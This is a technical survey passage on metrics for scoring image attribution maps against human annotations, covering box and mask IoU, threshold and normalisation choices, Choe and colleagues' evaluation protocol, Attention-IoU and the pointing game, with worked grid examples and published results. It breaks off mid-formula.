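# Localisation metrics for image attributions: box overlap, pointing games and distribution divergences

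## Attribution maps, human annotations and what is compared

An attribution map is a grid of numbers, one per pixel of an image, that measures how much each pixel counted towards a model's output. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that takes an image such as a photograph or an X-ray and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. Researchers also call these maps saliency maps or heatmaps, because software tends to display them as a coloured overlay with high values in red. A localisation metric scores a map by comparing it with an annotated region, the set of pixels that a person has marked as the object or the medical finding. Researchers can use these scores to compare attribution methods over thousands of images, too many to inspect by eye.

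In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the parts of the input, and say that no method can do this without making assumptions. Four methods are common. A gradient map gives each pixel the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed a little. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. Occlusion slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. LIME divides the image into small patches of similar pixels, switches random subsets of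 them off, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the attributions.

### Boxes, masks and radiologists' marks

Annotators mark an object with either a bounding box or a mask. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that holds the object, while a mask follows its outline pixel by pixel. Boxes are quicker to draw, but they include background. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen attribution methods on 1,000 photographs that came with masks. The masks covered 0.18 of the image on average, and tight boxes around them covered 0.59. Over the whole set, about seven-tenths of the boxed area is therefore background, and attribution that falls there still counts as inside the annotation.

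In medicine the annotators are radiologists, whose time is expensive. Two of the large early chest X-ray collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, came with labels for the whole image only, according to the overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. For *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) had 17 radiologists draw boxes around 22 kinds of local finding, such as a nodule or a rib fracture. Three radiologists independently read each of the 15,000 training images. For the 3,000 test images, two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the three readings and settled disagreements. The training file keeps all three sets of boxes, so anyone who scores maps on those images must decide how to merge them. The radiologists also recorded six image-wide labels, including pneumonia and tuberculosis, without drawing boxes for them. A map that explains a model's "pneumonia"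 output can therefore be compared only with the boxes of findings that may accompany the disease.

The classifier is usually trained without these annotations. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, trained its models on CheXpert's image labels alone and scored the maps against masks from a separate dataset, CheXlocalize.

### Preparing the map

Several steps between the attribution method and the metric can each change the score, but published comparisons often describe them in a sentence or two.

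The researcher has to choose which output to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show in *Grad-CAM* that, in a picture of a dog and a cat, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers only the cat and the map for "dog" only the dog. Under guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, the two maps are nearly identical. Explaining the wrong class would therefore greatly lower Grad-CAM's score but hardly change that of guided backpropagation.

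Nishankar and colleagues explain the class that the model predicted, while others explain the true class. These classes differ whenever the model is wrong. If it labels a dog on a sofa as "sofa", the map for "sofa" may highlight the sofa and miss the dog's box, while the map for "dog" explains an answer the model did not give. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, explain the predicted answer but tune and compare their methods on correctly answered questions, where the predicted and true answers are the same.

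There is also a choice between the raw class score, or logit, and the probability that the softmax function computes from all the logits together. If f_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability, the gradient of the probability is

∇p_c = p_c (∇f_c − Σ_k p_k ∇f_k).

The softmax sum runs over every class, so a map of the probability also reflects evidence about the other classes, and a pixel can gain credit for "dog" just because it lowers the score for "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues and Arras and colleagues both use the score before softmax. Sarpong and Commey include this choice in the first item of a checklist of what attribution studies should report.

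Some maps are much coarser than the image. Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and a 7 by 7 grid in several of the newer networks Nishankar and colleagues tested. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 7 by 7 grid spans 32 pixels. Interpolation can therefore spread attribution past the edge of a small object even when the high cell is in the right place. This lowers the map's score against a tight outline but hardly moves its highest point. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14 by 14 map covers a 16 by 16 pixel patch, which is too coarse to separate adjacent fingers.

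*Visual-TCAV* (2024) avoids the stretching by shrinking the mask to the map's grid. The type of interpolation may also matter. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports an effect that shrank by half when one upsampling operation was replaced with another, though it measured the effect with its own score rather than a localisation metric.

Many methods return signed values, where a negative number marks evidence against the class. Most localisation metrics need numbers that are zero or above, and there are several ways to get them. Take three pixels: one on the object with value +2, one on empty background with 0, and one on a rival object with −2. After rescaling so that the largest value is 1, the common treatments give:

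| Pixel | Raw value | Negatives set to zero | Absolute value | Min-max scaling of the signed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rival object | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class look as important as equally strong evidence for it. Min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, moves a background of zeros to the middle of the scale when the positive and negative extremes are equal in size. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that localisation gets worse without that step. The benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also keeps only positive attribution, partly because methods of the Grad-CAM family produce only positive attribution. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before they rescale, so the gradient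 maps in their comparison include evidence both for and against the class, while the Grad-CAM maps include only evidence for it.

Setting negative attributions to zero can leave an empty map. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) score such a map as 0, whereas Arras and colleagues drop the images on which Grad-CAM is zero everywhere. Empty maps therefore lower a method's average only under the first convention.

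A gradient map of a colour image has three numbers per pixel, one for each channel. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine them and tried ten rules. The best rule depended on the metric. Summing the squares suited the metric that adds up attribution inside the object, while taking the largest absolute value across the channels suited the metric that ranks pixels. They report each method under its best rule, so their figures tend to reflect what a method can reach with tuning.

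### Normalisation can reorder methods

Different methods produce raw values on different scales. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) gives the example of one method that produces probability differences between 0 and 1 and another that typically produces tiny numbers around zero. Researchers therefore normalise each map, most often by min-max scaling or by dividing by the maximum. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that earlier work used both, and that it commonly used a cut-off of 0.2 to decide which pixels count as highlighted.

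Dividing by the maximum and min-max scaling are not interchangeable. Suppose a signed map runs from −0.1 to 0.4 and most of the background is at 0. Dividing by the maximum leaves the background at 0, but min-max scaling moves it to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is exactly the cut-off. If a single stray pixel has the value −0.4, min-max scaling raises the background to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and nearly the whole image is above the cut-off.

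Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much normalisation affects localisation scores on photographs of birds. They drew a box round the highlighted pixels of each map and counted how often it matched the annotated box, averaging over three levels of strictness and three networks. Hide-and-Seek, a training technique that blanks out random patches so that the network learns to use more of the object, scored 60.58 per cent with min-max scaling and 65.37 with division by the maximum. It scored 58.09 when the highest values were capped, and 67.85 with their own normalisation, which cuts away the lowest values first. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM and the method Hide-and-Seek was meant to improve, scored 61.13 with min-max scaling and 62.37 with division by the maximum. Hide-and-Seek therefore scores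 slightly below class activation mapping with min-max scaling, but three points above it with division by the maximum.

Kim and colleagues had already picked the best cut-off for each case, but this did not help because the stray low values differ from image to image and the same cut-off applies to every image. The size of the problem depends on the data. On ImageNet, a collection of general photographs where the lowest values vary less, Hide-and-Seek scored between 62.57 and 64.08 under the four normalisations.

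### What a metric can take from a map

A metric can use a thresholded region, a single peak, or all the values. For a thresholded region, the researcher picks a cut-off and keeps the pixels above it, which turns the map into a shape like the annotation. Two fractions then describe how the shapes agree. Writing H for the highlighted pixels and A for the annotated ones, and |H| for the number of pixels in H:

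- pixel precision = |H ∩ A| / |H|, the fraction of highlighted pixels that lie in the annotated region;
- pixel recall = |H ∩ A| / |A|, the fraction of the annotated region that is highlighted.

Precision falls when the map highlights pixels outside the object, and recall falls when it misses part of the object. Intersection over union combines both errors in one number. The pointing game uses only the highest-valued pixel. Mass share, Jensen-Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance use every value, so low values across the background, which a threshold would remove, worsen the map's score.

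These preparation steps therefore affect some metrics more than others. Min-max scaling and division by the maximum both preserve the ranking of pixels by value, so the peak stays where it was, as does a region defined as the top tenth of pixels. A region defined by a fixed cut-off can change completely, as the bird photographs show. For metrics that use all the values, dividing by a constant has no effect once the map is normalised to sum to 1, but adding a constant puts attribution on every pixel. Taking absolute values can change the peak, the region and the full distribution, since a strongly negative pixel may become the new peak. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which studied models that predict where people look in a picture, found that reshaping a map's distribution of values changed every metric it examined except the area under the ROC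 curve, which depends only on the ranking of the pixels.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A high score shows that the map agrees with a person's annotations, but not whether it agrees with the model. The standard terms for this distinction come from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. For image maps, plausibility means agreement with the region people expect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. These two requirements correspond to recall and precision, measured against the pixels the model used, for which no annotations exist.

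If a classifier recognises cows by the grass under them, a faithful map highlights the grass, but a map that highlights the cow scores higher on localisation metrics even though it misdescribes the model. Whether human regions are the right target is a question for later. Faithfulness tests alter the image instead of comparing the map with human regions. In the sign-language study, deleting pixels in the order given by a Grad-CAM map lowered the model's confidence much faster than deleting them at random (the area under the confidence curve was 0.081 against 0.211), and the test needed no human annotations.

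### Four maps on a small grid

A 10 by 10 grid makes the metrics easy to compare by hand. Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, and the annotated region is the 16-pixel square in rows 1–4 and columns 1–4. Three of the four maps each spread their attribution evenly over a square of the same size, with 1/16 on each pixel, and the fourth puts all its attribution on one pixel. All other pixels are zero, and the highlighted region is every pixel above zero. An even map has no single highest pixel, so one pixel is marked as its peak.

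| Map | Where the attribution lies | Peak | Pixel precision | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | rows 1–4, columns 3–6 | row 2, column 4 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| ADJACENT | rows 1–4, columns 5–8 | row 2, column 5 | 0/16 = 0 | 0/16 = 0 |
| DISTANT | rows 7–10, columns 7–10 | any of its pixels | 0/16 = 0 | 0/16 = 0 |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | row 2, column 2 | row 2, column 2 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |

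SINGLE-PIXEL has perfect precision although it covers only one-sixteenth of the annotated square. Precision and recall are both zero for ADJACENT, which touches the square along its entire right side, and for DISTANT, which lies in the opposite corner of the grid.

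## Thresholding a map and measuring box or mask overlap

After a threshold turns a map into a region, intersection over union (IoU) measures how well that region matches the annotation. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Much of the practice comes from weakly supervised object localisation, in which researchers train a classifier on image labels alone and then test whether its maps can locate the object.

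Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for this purpose, along with a short recipe for getting a box out of a map:

1. Keep the pixels whose value is above 20 per cent of the map's maximum.
2. Group the kept pixels into connected components, which are patches of touching pixels, and discard all but the largest.
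3. Draw the tightest upright box around that component.
4. Count a success if the IoU of this box with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

They did this for each of the network's top five classes and counted an image as correct if one of the five had both the right label and a good enough box. Their best network had an error of 42.9 per cent on the ImageNet test set. They then kept the same maps and changed only how they picked the five boxes, taking a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose one for the third. This lowered the error to 37.1 per cent.

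An earlier method for turning a map into a box relied even more on processing. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worried that a gradient map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object. They used the top 5 per cent of pixels to model the object's colours and the bottom 30 per cent to model the background's, then used a segmentation algorithm to label every pixel as object or background by colour. They drew the box around the largest connected patch of object pixels. A good score under this procedure therefore depends partly on the segmentation algorithm.

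A box also hides the shape of the highlight. Suppose a map highlights only the four diagonal pixels of the 4 by 4 annotated square from the example grid. If the software treats pixels that touch at a corner as connected, the tightest box is the whole square and the IoU is 1, although the map highlights only a quarter of it. If the software requires a shared edge, the largest component is a single pixel and the IoU is 1/16.

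### IoU from precision and recall

Where the annotation is a mask, the box step is unnecessary and the highlighted pixels can go straight into the comparison. Write I for the number of shared pixels, P for pixel precision and R for pixel recall. Since P = I/|H| and R = I/|A|, the highlighted region has I/P pixels and the annotated region has I/R. Their union counts the shared pixels once:

|H ∪ A| = I/P + I/R − I.

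Dividing I by this gives

IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1) = PR / (P + R − PR).

When no pixels are shared, the last expression becomes 0/0, but the IoU is 0. Pixel F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The four example maps score as follows.

| Map | Pixel precision | Pixel recall | IoU | Pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8/24 = 0.333 | 0.5 |
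| ADJACENT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DISTANT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | 1 | 0.0625 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 0.118 |

All four would count as misses at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. This threshold is fairly strict about position, since two boxes of equal size pass only if one is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width.

Everything SINGLE-PIXEL highlights is on the object, yet it scores far below HALF-OVERLAPPING, which puts half of its attribution on the background. IoU can never exceed the smaller of precision and recall, so a highlight that lies wholly inside the object must still cover at least half of it to pass. This requirement is reasonable for finding objects but much less reasonable for explaining a classifier, because a network may need only a dog's face to recognise the dog.

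The objection applies to the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which searches for the smallest region whose blurring makes the classifier stop recognising the object. It selected the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect such maps to do especially well at localisation, and ran the localisation test only for completeness.

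F1 and IoU always rank two maps of the same image in the same order, since IoU = F1/(2 − F1), but their averages over many images can rank two methods differently. A method with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images has a mean IoU of 0.5 and a mean F1 of 0.67. A second method with IoUs of 1 and 0.05 has a higher mean IoU, 0.525, but a lower mean F1, 0.55. Mean IoU therefore gives more weight to a few excellent fits than mean F1 does.

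A researcher can highlight the pixels above a fixed value or the k pixels with the highest values. Rescaling the map doesn't change which pixels are in the top k, but if k is smaller than the number of annotated pixels, |A|, the IoU cannot exceed k/|A|. In Nishankar and colleagues' photographs, the average mask covers 18% of the image and the average box covers 59%. A perfect map that highlights the top 10% of pixels could therefore reach only 0.10/0.18 = 0.56 against a mask of average size and 0.10/0.59 = 0.17 against a box of average size. Setting k to |A| removes this limit and makes precision and recall equal, but the size of the highlighted region then depends on the annotation used to test it.

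### How much the cut-off decides

Suppose a map has the value 1 on the four central pixels of the annotated square, 0.3 on the other twelve, and 0.15 on the nine pixels that border the square on its right and lower sides. A cut-off of 10 per cent of the maximum highlights all 25 pixels, and the IoU is 16/25 = 0.64. At 20 per cent the highlight is exactly the square and the IoU is 1. At 45 per cent only the four central pixels remain and the IoU is 0.25.

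Real images behave similarly. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) applies the box method to radar images with a cut-off of 45 per cent. At 30 per cent the box took in too much background, and at higher values it covered only part of the object. The best of three cut-offs also differed from image to image, and the paper leaves a cut-off that adapts to each image for future work.

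Even the rule for applying a cut-off matters. Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs under three rules. Value thresholding keeps pixels above a fraction of the maximum. Energy thresholding keeps the highest pixels that together hold a given share of the map's total. Mean thresholding keeps pixels above a multiple of the map's average. They tuned the cut-off for each method on held-out images and reported the percentage of photographs on which the box missed:

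| Method | Value rule | Energy rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |

Excitation backprop passes evidence for a class back through the network, layer by layer. Under the value rule it is level with the gradient map and behind the learned mask. Under the energy rule it beats both by more than four points. The learned mask has the lowest error under the value rule, but under the mean rule it is behind the gradient map as well. Grad-CAM hardly moves. A paper that reported any one of these columns would be accurate, and its ranking would still owe a good deal to the choice of rule. (A contrastive variant of excitation backprop, which compares a class with its alternatives, missed on 57.0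 per cent of images although its maps do best in the pointing game.)

The tuned cut-offs also differ, ranging from 0.05 for guided backpropagation to 0.30 for Grad-CAM and occlusion under the value rule, so the usual 0.2 would not have been the best choice for any of the three.

Giving every method its most favourable cut-off removes the suspicion that one lost because of a bad threshold. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports a search in steps of 0.05 over raw values and over percentages of pixels, plus a similar search over multiples of the mean, and compares methods at the best setting of each. The result is a best-case score, and its meaning depends on whether the researcher picks one cut-off for the whole dataset or one for each image.

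Taking the highest IoU over all cut-offs for each image is very lenient, because the lowest cut-off highlights the whole image and already gives an IoU equal to the fraction of the image that the annotation covers. If a box covers 0.59 of the image, a map of random numbers scores at least 0.59, above the pass mark of 0.5.

### The protocol of Choe and colleagues

By 2020, papers had reported steady progress since class activation mapping. The share of images with both the right label and a good box had risen from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on bird photographs and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe and colleagues suspected that part of this gain came from how researchers had set their thresholds. The customary threshold was 0.2, but CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, used 0.15, and other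 papers had searched for a value, some of them on the test images.

Their protocol replaces the fixed cut-off with a maximum. For a cut-off τ and an IoU bar δ, box accuracy is the fraction of the N images whose predicted box clears the bar:

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = (1/N) Σ_n 1[ IoU(box(s_n, τ), B_n) ≥ δ ],

where s_n is the normalised map of image n, B_n is its annotated box, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. MaxBoxAcc(δ) is the highest value of BoxAcc over all τ. Because the maximum comes after the averaging, all images share one cut-off, which is why normalisation could still reorder methods in the comparison by Kim and colleagues.

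For masks the protocol needs no cut-off at all. It computes precision and recall over the pixels of all images together, at every τ, and sums the area under the curve that joins them:

PxAP = Σ_l Prec(τ_l) · (Rec(τ_l) − Rec(τ_{l−1})).

Because the pixels are pooled, an image with a large object has more influence than one with a small object.

Choe and colleagues also evaluated each map for the true class, which keeps classification errors out of the score. For each method, they tried 30 random settings of the training options and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. Averaged over three networks, class activation mapping reached a MaxBoxAcc of 63.5 per cent on ImageNet. CutMix, the best of five later methods, scored 0.3 points higher. Across ImageNet, the bird photographs and a third collection with masks, the largest average gain over class activation mapping was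 0.2 points, so almost none of the previously reported progress remained.

The annotated images set aside for tuning gave better results when used for training. A simple network trained on ten images per class, annotated with boxes, reached 66.3 per cent on ImageNet, above every weakly supervised method. On the bird dataset, with about five images per class, it reached 92.0 per cent, against 70.8 for the best weakly supervised results.

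The protocol still takes its cut-off from the test annotations, which are not available in practice. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, tested how much this inflates the scores. For class activation mapping, choosing the cut-off on separate images with human-drawn boxes lowered the score only slightly, from 70.40 to 69.50 per cent on birds and from 64.06 to 63.90 on ImageNet. The quality of the boxes used to choose the cut-off matters far more. With boxes from Selective Search, an algorithm that merges similar patches of an image into candidate objects, the bird score was 27.97 per cent, compared with 69.89 with the test boxes.

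Murtaza and colleagues also recommend average IoU rather than the share of images with IoU above 0.5, because under the latter a box that barely passes counts the same as one that fits perfectly. On ImageNet, class activation mapping scores higher than Hide-and-Seek on the share above 0.5 (64.06 to 63.77) but lower on average IoU (57.89 to 58.49). Both margins are under a point, so the two methods are probably about equal.

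The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), averages over overlap thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and reaches the same conclusion. It also applies the protocol to attribution methods, which localisation papers had rarely tested. On the dataset with masks, the average PxAP was 60.5 for class activation mapping, 54.8 for the plain gradient map and 57.5 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. None of the six gradient-based variants matched class activation mapping, even after blurring to reduce their noise.

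Fixed cut-offs are still in use. *Region-CAM* (2025) draws its box around the largest segment above 35 per cent of the maximum and describes this as common practice. Its main scores require an IoU of at least 0.5 and the right class as the network's first choice or among its first five, depending on the score, so they mix classification with localisation again, as was done before 2020. The paper also compares methods over a range of cut-offs, and Region-CAM stays ahead of the three others throughout, which is much better evidence than a win at 35 per cent alone.

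### Boxes drawn without looking at the image

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a box in the middle of the picture is often right. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) measured a localisation error on ImageNet of 46.3 per cent for a central rectangle with half the area of the image, and 59.7 per cent for a box around the entire image. The IoU of the whole-image box is the fraction of the image that the annotation fills, so roughly four photographs in ten have an annotated box that covers at least half the frame.

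Many attribution methods look weak against this baseline. The gradient map had an error of 41.7 per cent, 4.6 points lower than the central rectangle's. Class activation mapping, at 48.1 per cent, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the class score backwards through the network, at 57.8 per cent, both did worse than the rectangle. Dabkowski and Gal's method, which trains a second network to produce the maps, had the lowest error at 36.9 per cent.

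The figures for rival methods come from Fong and Vedaldi, and the gradient map's 41.7 per cent error is its result under the mean rule. Under the value rule, its error is 46.0 per cent and its lead over the rectangle shrinks to 0.3 points. Most of the gradient map's apparent skill on this test thus depends on the choice of rule, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

These figures also rank the gradient map above class activation mapping, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, with top-five errors of 43.0 per cent for class activation mapping and 50.6 per cent for gradient maps on a closely related network. The studies differ in how they drew the boxes and in whether they required the right label. I would not treat either ranking as settled, and researchers who copy rival methods' numbers from older papers into a benchmark should not either.

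Choe and colleagues use a similar baseline, a smooth bump of attribution in the centre of every image. Under MaxBoxAcc, it scores 52.5 per cent on ImageNet and 59.7 per cent on the bird images, where about two-thirds of the models trained with randomly chosen settings scored below it. Without such a baseline, the reader cannot tell how much of an IoU result comes from people's tendency to centre the subject when they take photographs.

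### Images with several annotated regions

The procedure produces one box, but an image may contain two dogs or a dozen lesions. The usual ImageNet rule, which Choe and colleagues and Dabkowski and Gal both follow, counts the box as correct if it matches any annotated box, so a map that highlights only one of two dogs gets full credit.

The opposite mistake occurs when highlights merge. Suppose the example grid has a second annotated square in rows 1–4 and columns 7–10, and a map highlights both squares and the two columns between them. The single box around this highlight covers 40 pixels. Its IoU with either square is 16/40 = 0.4, a miss, even though the highlight contains all of both objects. Comparing the highlighted pixels with both squares together gives an IoU of 32/40 = 0.8.

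*Lesion Detection on Leaves using Class Activation Maps* (2023) keeps a box for every sufficiently large component, but Grad-CAM's coarse highlights often merged neighbouring lesions into one large box. Mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, pairs each predicted box with at most one annotated box and counts the other lesions inside it as missed. On 400 test images the score was 0.17, even with the required IoU lowered to 0.001. A substitute that counts every lesion enclosed by a predicted box gave 0.45. This substitute no longer penalises merged boxes, but it doesn't penalise size either, so a box around the whole leaf would capture every lesion.

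The later version of Choe and colleagues' box metric draws a box around every component and takes the best match between any predicted box and any annotated one. This helps when the object is not the largest highlight. Because the metric needs only one match, it does not show whether a map found all the regions. Mask overlap with the union of the regions is lower when some are missed, though a large region can outweigh several small ones.

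### Attention-IoU

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, remove the threshold altogether. They wanted to measure whether a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, and needed a score that could compare a map with a mask or with another map. Both inputs are first rescaled to sum to 1. With m_i and a_i for the values of the map and the annotation at pixel i,

Attention-IoU = Σ m_i a_i / Σ ((m_i + a_i)/2)².

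The numerator is large where both inputs have high values, and the denominator corresponds to the union. Identical inputs score 1. On the example grid, HALF-OVERLAPPING scores 0.667 and SINGLE-PIXEL 0.211, both well above their ordinary IoUs of 0.333 and 0.0625, so the two scales are not interchangeable. SINGLE-PIXEL still ranks below HALF-OVERLAPPING, so maps that fill the object keep their advantage even without a threshold.

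Serianni and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. They trained classifiers on versions in which the background matched the type of bird in 50 to 100 per cent of the images. As the match became perfect, the average score of Grad-CAM maps against the bird's mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Between these end points the overlap score dropped by 42 per cent and the accuracy by 74 per cent, although they write that the two falls are almost exactly proportional. An overlap score that drops as a model comes to depend on the background is useful, but it cannot stand in for the accuracy loss.

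The score also shares the main weakness of ordinary IoU. If the map and the annotation have no pixel in common, every product m_i a_i is zero, and so is the score, however far the highlight is from the object. ADJACENT and DISTANT therefore both score 0. Jensen-Shannon divergence is supposed to fix this problem.

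## The pointing game

The pointing game needs neither a threshold nor a box, because it uses only the highest pixel of a map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to compare attribution methods on crowded scenes. The steps are:

1. Take an image and a class that annotators have marked in it, such as "dog".
2. Compute the map for that class, whether or not the classifier predicts it.
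3. Find the pixel with the highest value.
4. Count a hit if this pixel lies inside any annotated instance of the class, and a miss if it does not.
5. Divide hits by hits plus misses for each class, and average the results over the classes.

A photograph of a dog on a sofa gives two tests, one with the "dog" map and one with the "sofa" map. A photograph of two dogs gives only one test because both dogs share the "dog" map, and a peak on either dog is a hit.

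Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure only how well a map picks out the requested class. The annotation supplies the class, so a wrong prediction does not count as a miss. The map need not cover the object, so a peak on a dog's nose scores as well as a highlight over its whole body. They also argued that the game is a fairer way to compare different kinds of map because it involves little processing. It has no cut-off to tune, and rescaling a map does not change its result.

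Averaging over classes gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. If a method hits 90 of 100 dogs but only 2 of 10 parrots, its score is the mean of 90 and 20 per cent, or 55 per cent, even though it hit 84 per cent of all the animals.

### The 2016 results

Zhang and colleagues used everyday photographs from two datasets. The 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) have bounding boxes, and the 40,137 validation images of COCO have segmentation masks. COCO has 80 classes, and many of its images contain objects from several of them.

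They enlarged every annotated region by a 15-pixel margin, mainly to accommodate class activation mapping. They had scaled the shorter side of each image to 224 pixels, and class activation maps have only 7 cells along that side, so the centre of the correct cell can be up to 16 pixels from the object in either direction.

A large object makes the game trivial, so they also reported scores on a difficult subset. In these images, the instances of the class together cover less than a quarter of the picture, and at least one other class is present. The table gives their results for GoogLeNet, the network on which most methods did best. The last column comes from a separate box test.

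| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult | Box error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 | – |
| Gradient map | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 41.6 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 | 57.8 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 48.1 |
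| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

The baseline in the first row points at the middle of every VOC07 photograph, using no classifier or attribution map, and scores 69.5 per cent. Deconvolution, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, scores less than five points more. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 per cent, below the centre baseline, on a smaller network called CNN-S.

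The contrastive method has the highest score in every pointing column. Its score is 13 points lower on the difficult subset of VOC07 than on the full set, while the centre baseline's is 27 points lower. The method closes 51 per cent of the gap between the centre baseline and a perfect score on the full set, and 52 per cent on the difficult subset. Its lower score on the difficult subset therefore mostly reflects the loss of easy hits.

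Excitation backprop starts with a probability of 1 at the output unit for the class and spreads it down the network. Each unit i passes its probability to the units j that feed it through positive weights, in the proportions

P(j | i) = a_j w_ji / Σ_k a_k w_ki,

where a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ji is its weight into unit i, and the sum covers the positive weights only. The map shows how much probability reaches each position in a chosen layer. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the plain map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra, because the two classes share many units. The contrastive version creates an artificial "not elephant" output by reversing the sign of the elephant weights. It subtracts the map for that output, which cancels the shared units, and sets negative values to zero.

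Much of the advantage comes from telling classes apart. When Zhang and colleagues added the same subtraction to deconvolution, its score on the difficult VOC07 images rose from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. The subtraction left class activation mapping at 61.9 per cent, because that method's "not elephant" map is the exact negative of its "elephant" map. Subtracting one from the other doubles every value without moving the peak.

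### The same maps in a box test

The contrastive map does well in the pointing game but poorly when scored on boxes. For the last column of the table, Zhang and colleagues drew boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each labelled with its dominant object. They used the mean rule, with the multiple tuned for each method, and required an IoU of 0.5. Plain excitation backprop had the lowest error in the table, 38.7 per cent. The contrastive version had an error of 57.0 per cent, higher than the 46.3 per cent that Dabkowski and Gal measured for a plain central rectangle.

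Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that the box test favours maps that cover the whole of a dominant object, while the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part, because the subtraction removes whatever the class shares with its opposite. The tuning supports this explanation. The best multiple for the contrastive map was zero, the lowest they tried, so its box enclosed every pixel above zero and still failed more than half the time.

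Pointing scores are therefore more useful for checking whether a map separates the elephant from the zebra, and box errors are more useful when the goal is to outline the elephant.

### Chance, margins and the centre

A random point hits with a probability equal to the fraction of the image that the annotated region covers. A 30 by 30 object in a 224 by 224 image gives 900/50,176, or 1.8 per cent. A margin raises this considerably. For an object of w by h pixels in an image of W by H, with a margin of r pixels that stays inside the image, the chance of a hit is

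(wh + 2r(w + h) + πr²) / (WH),

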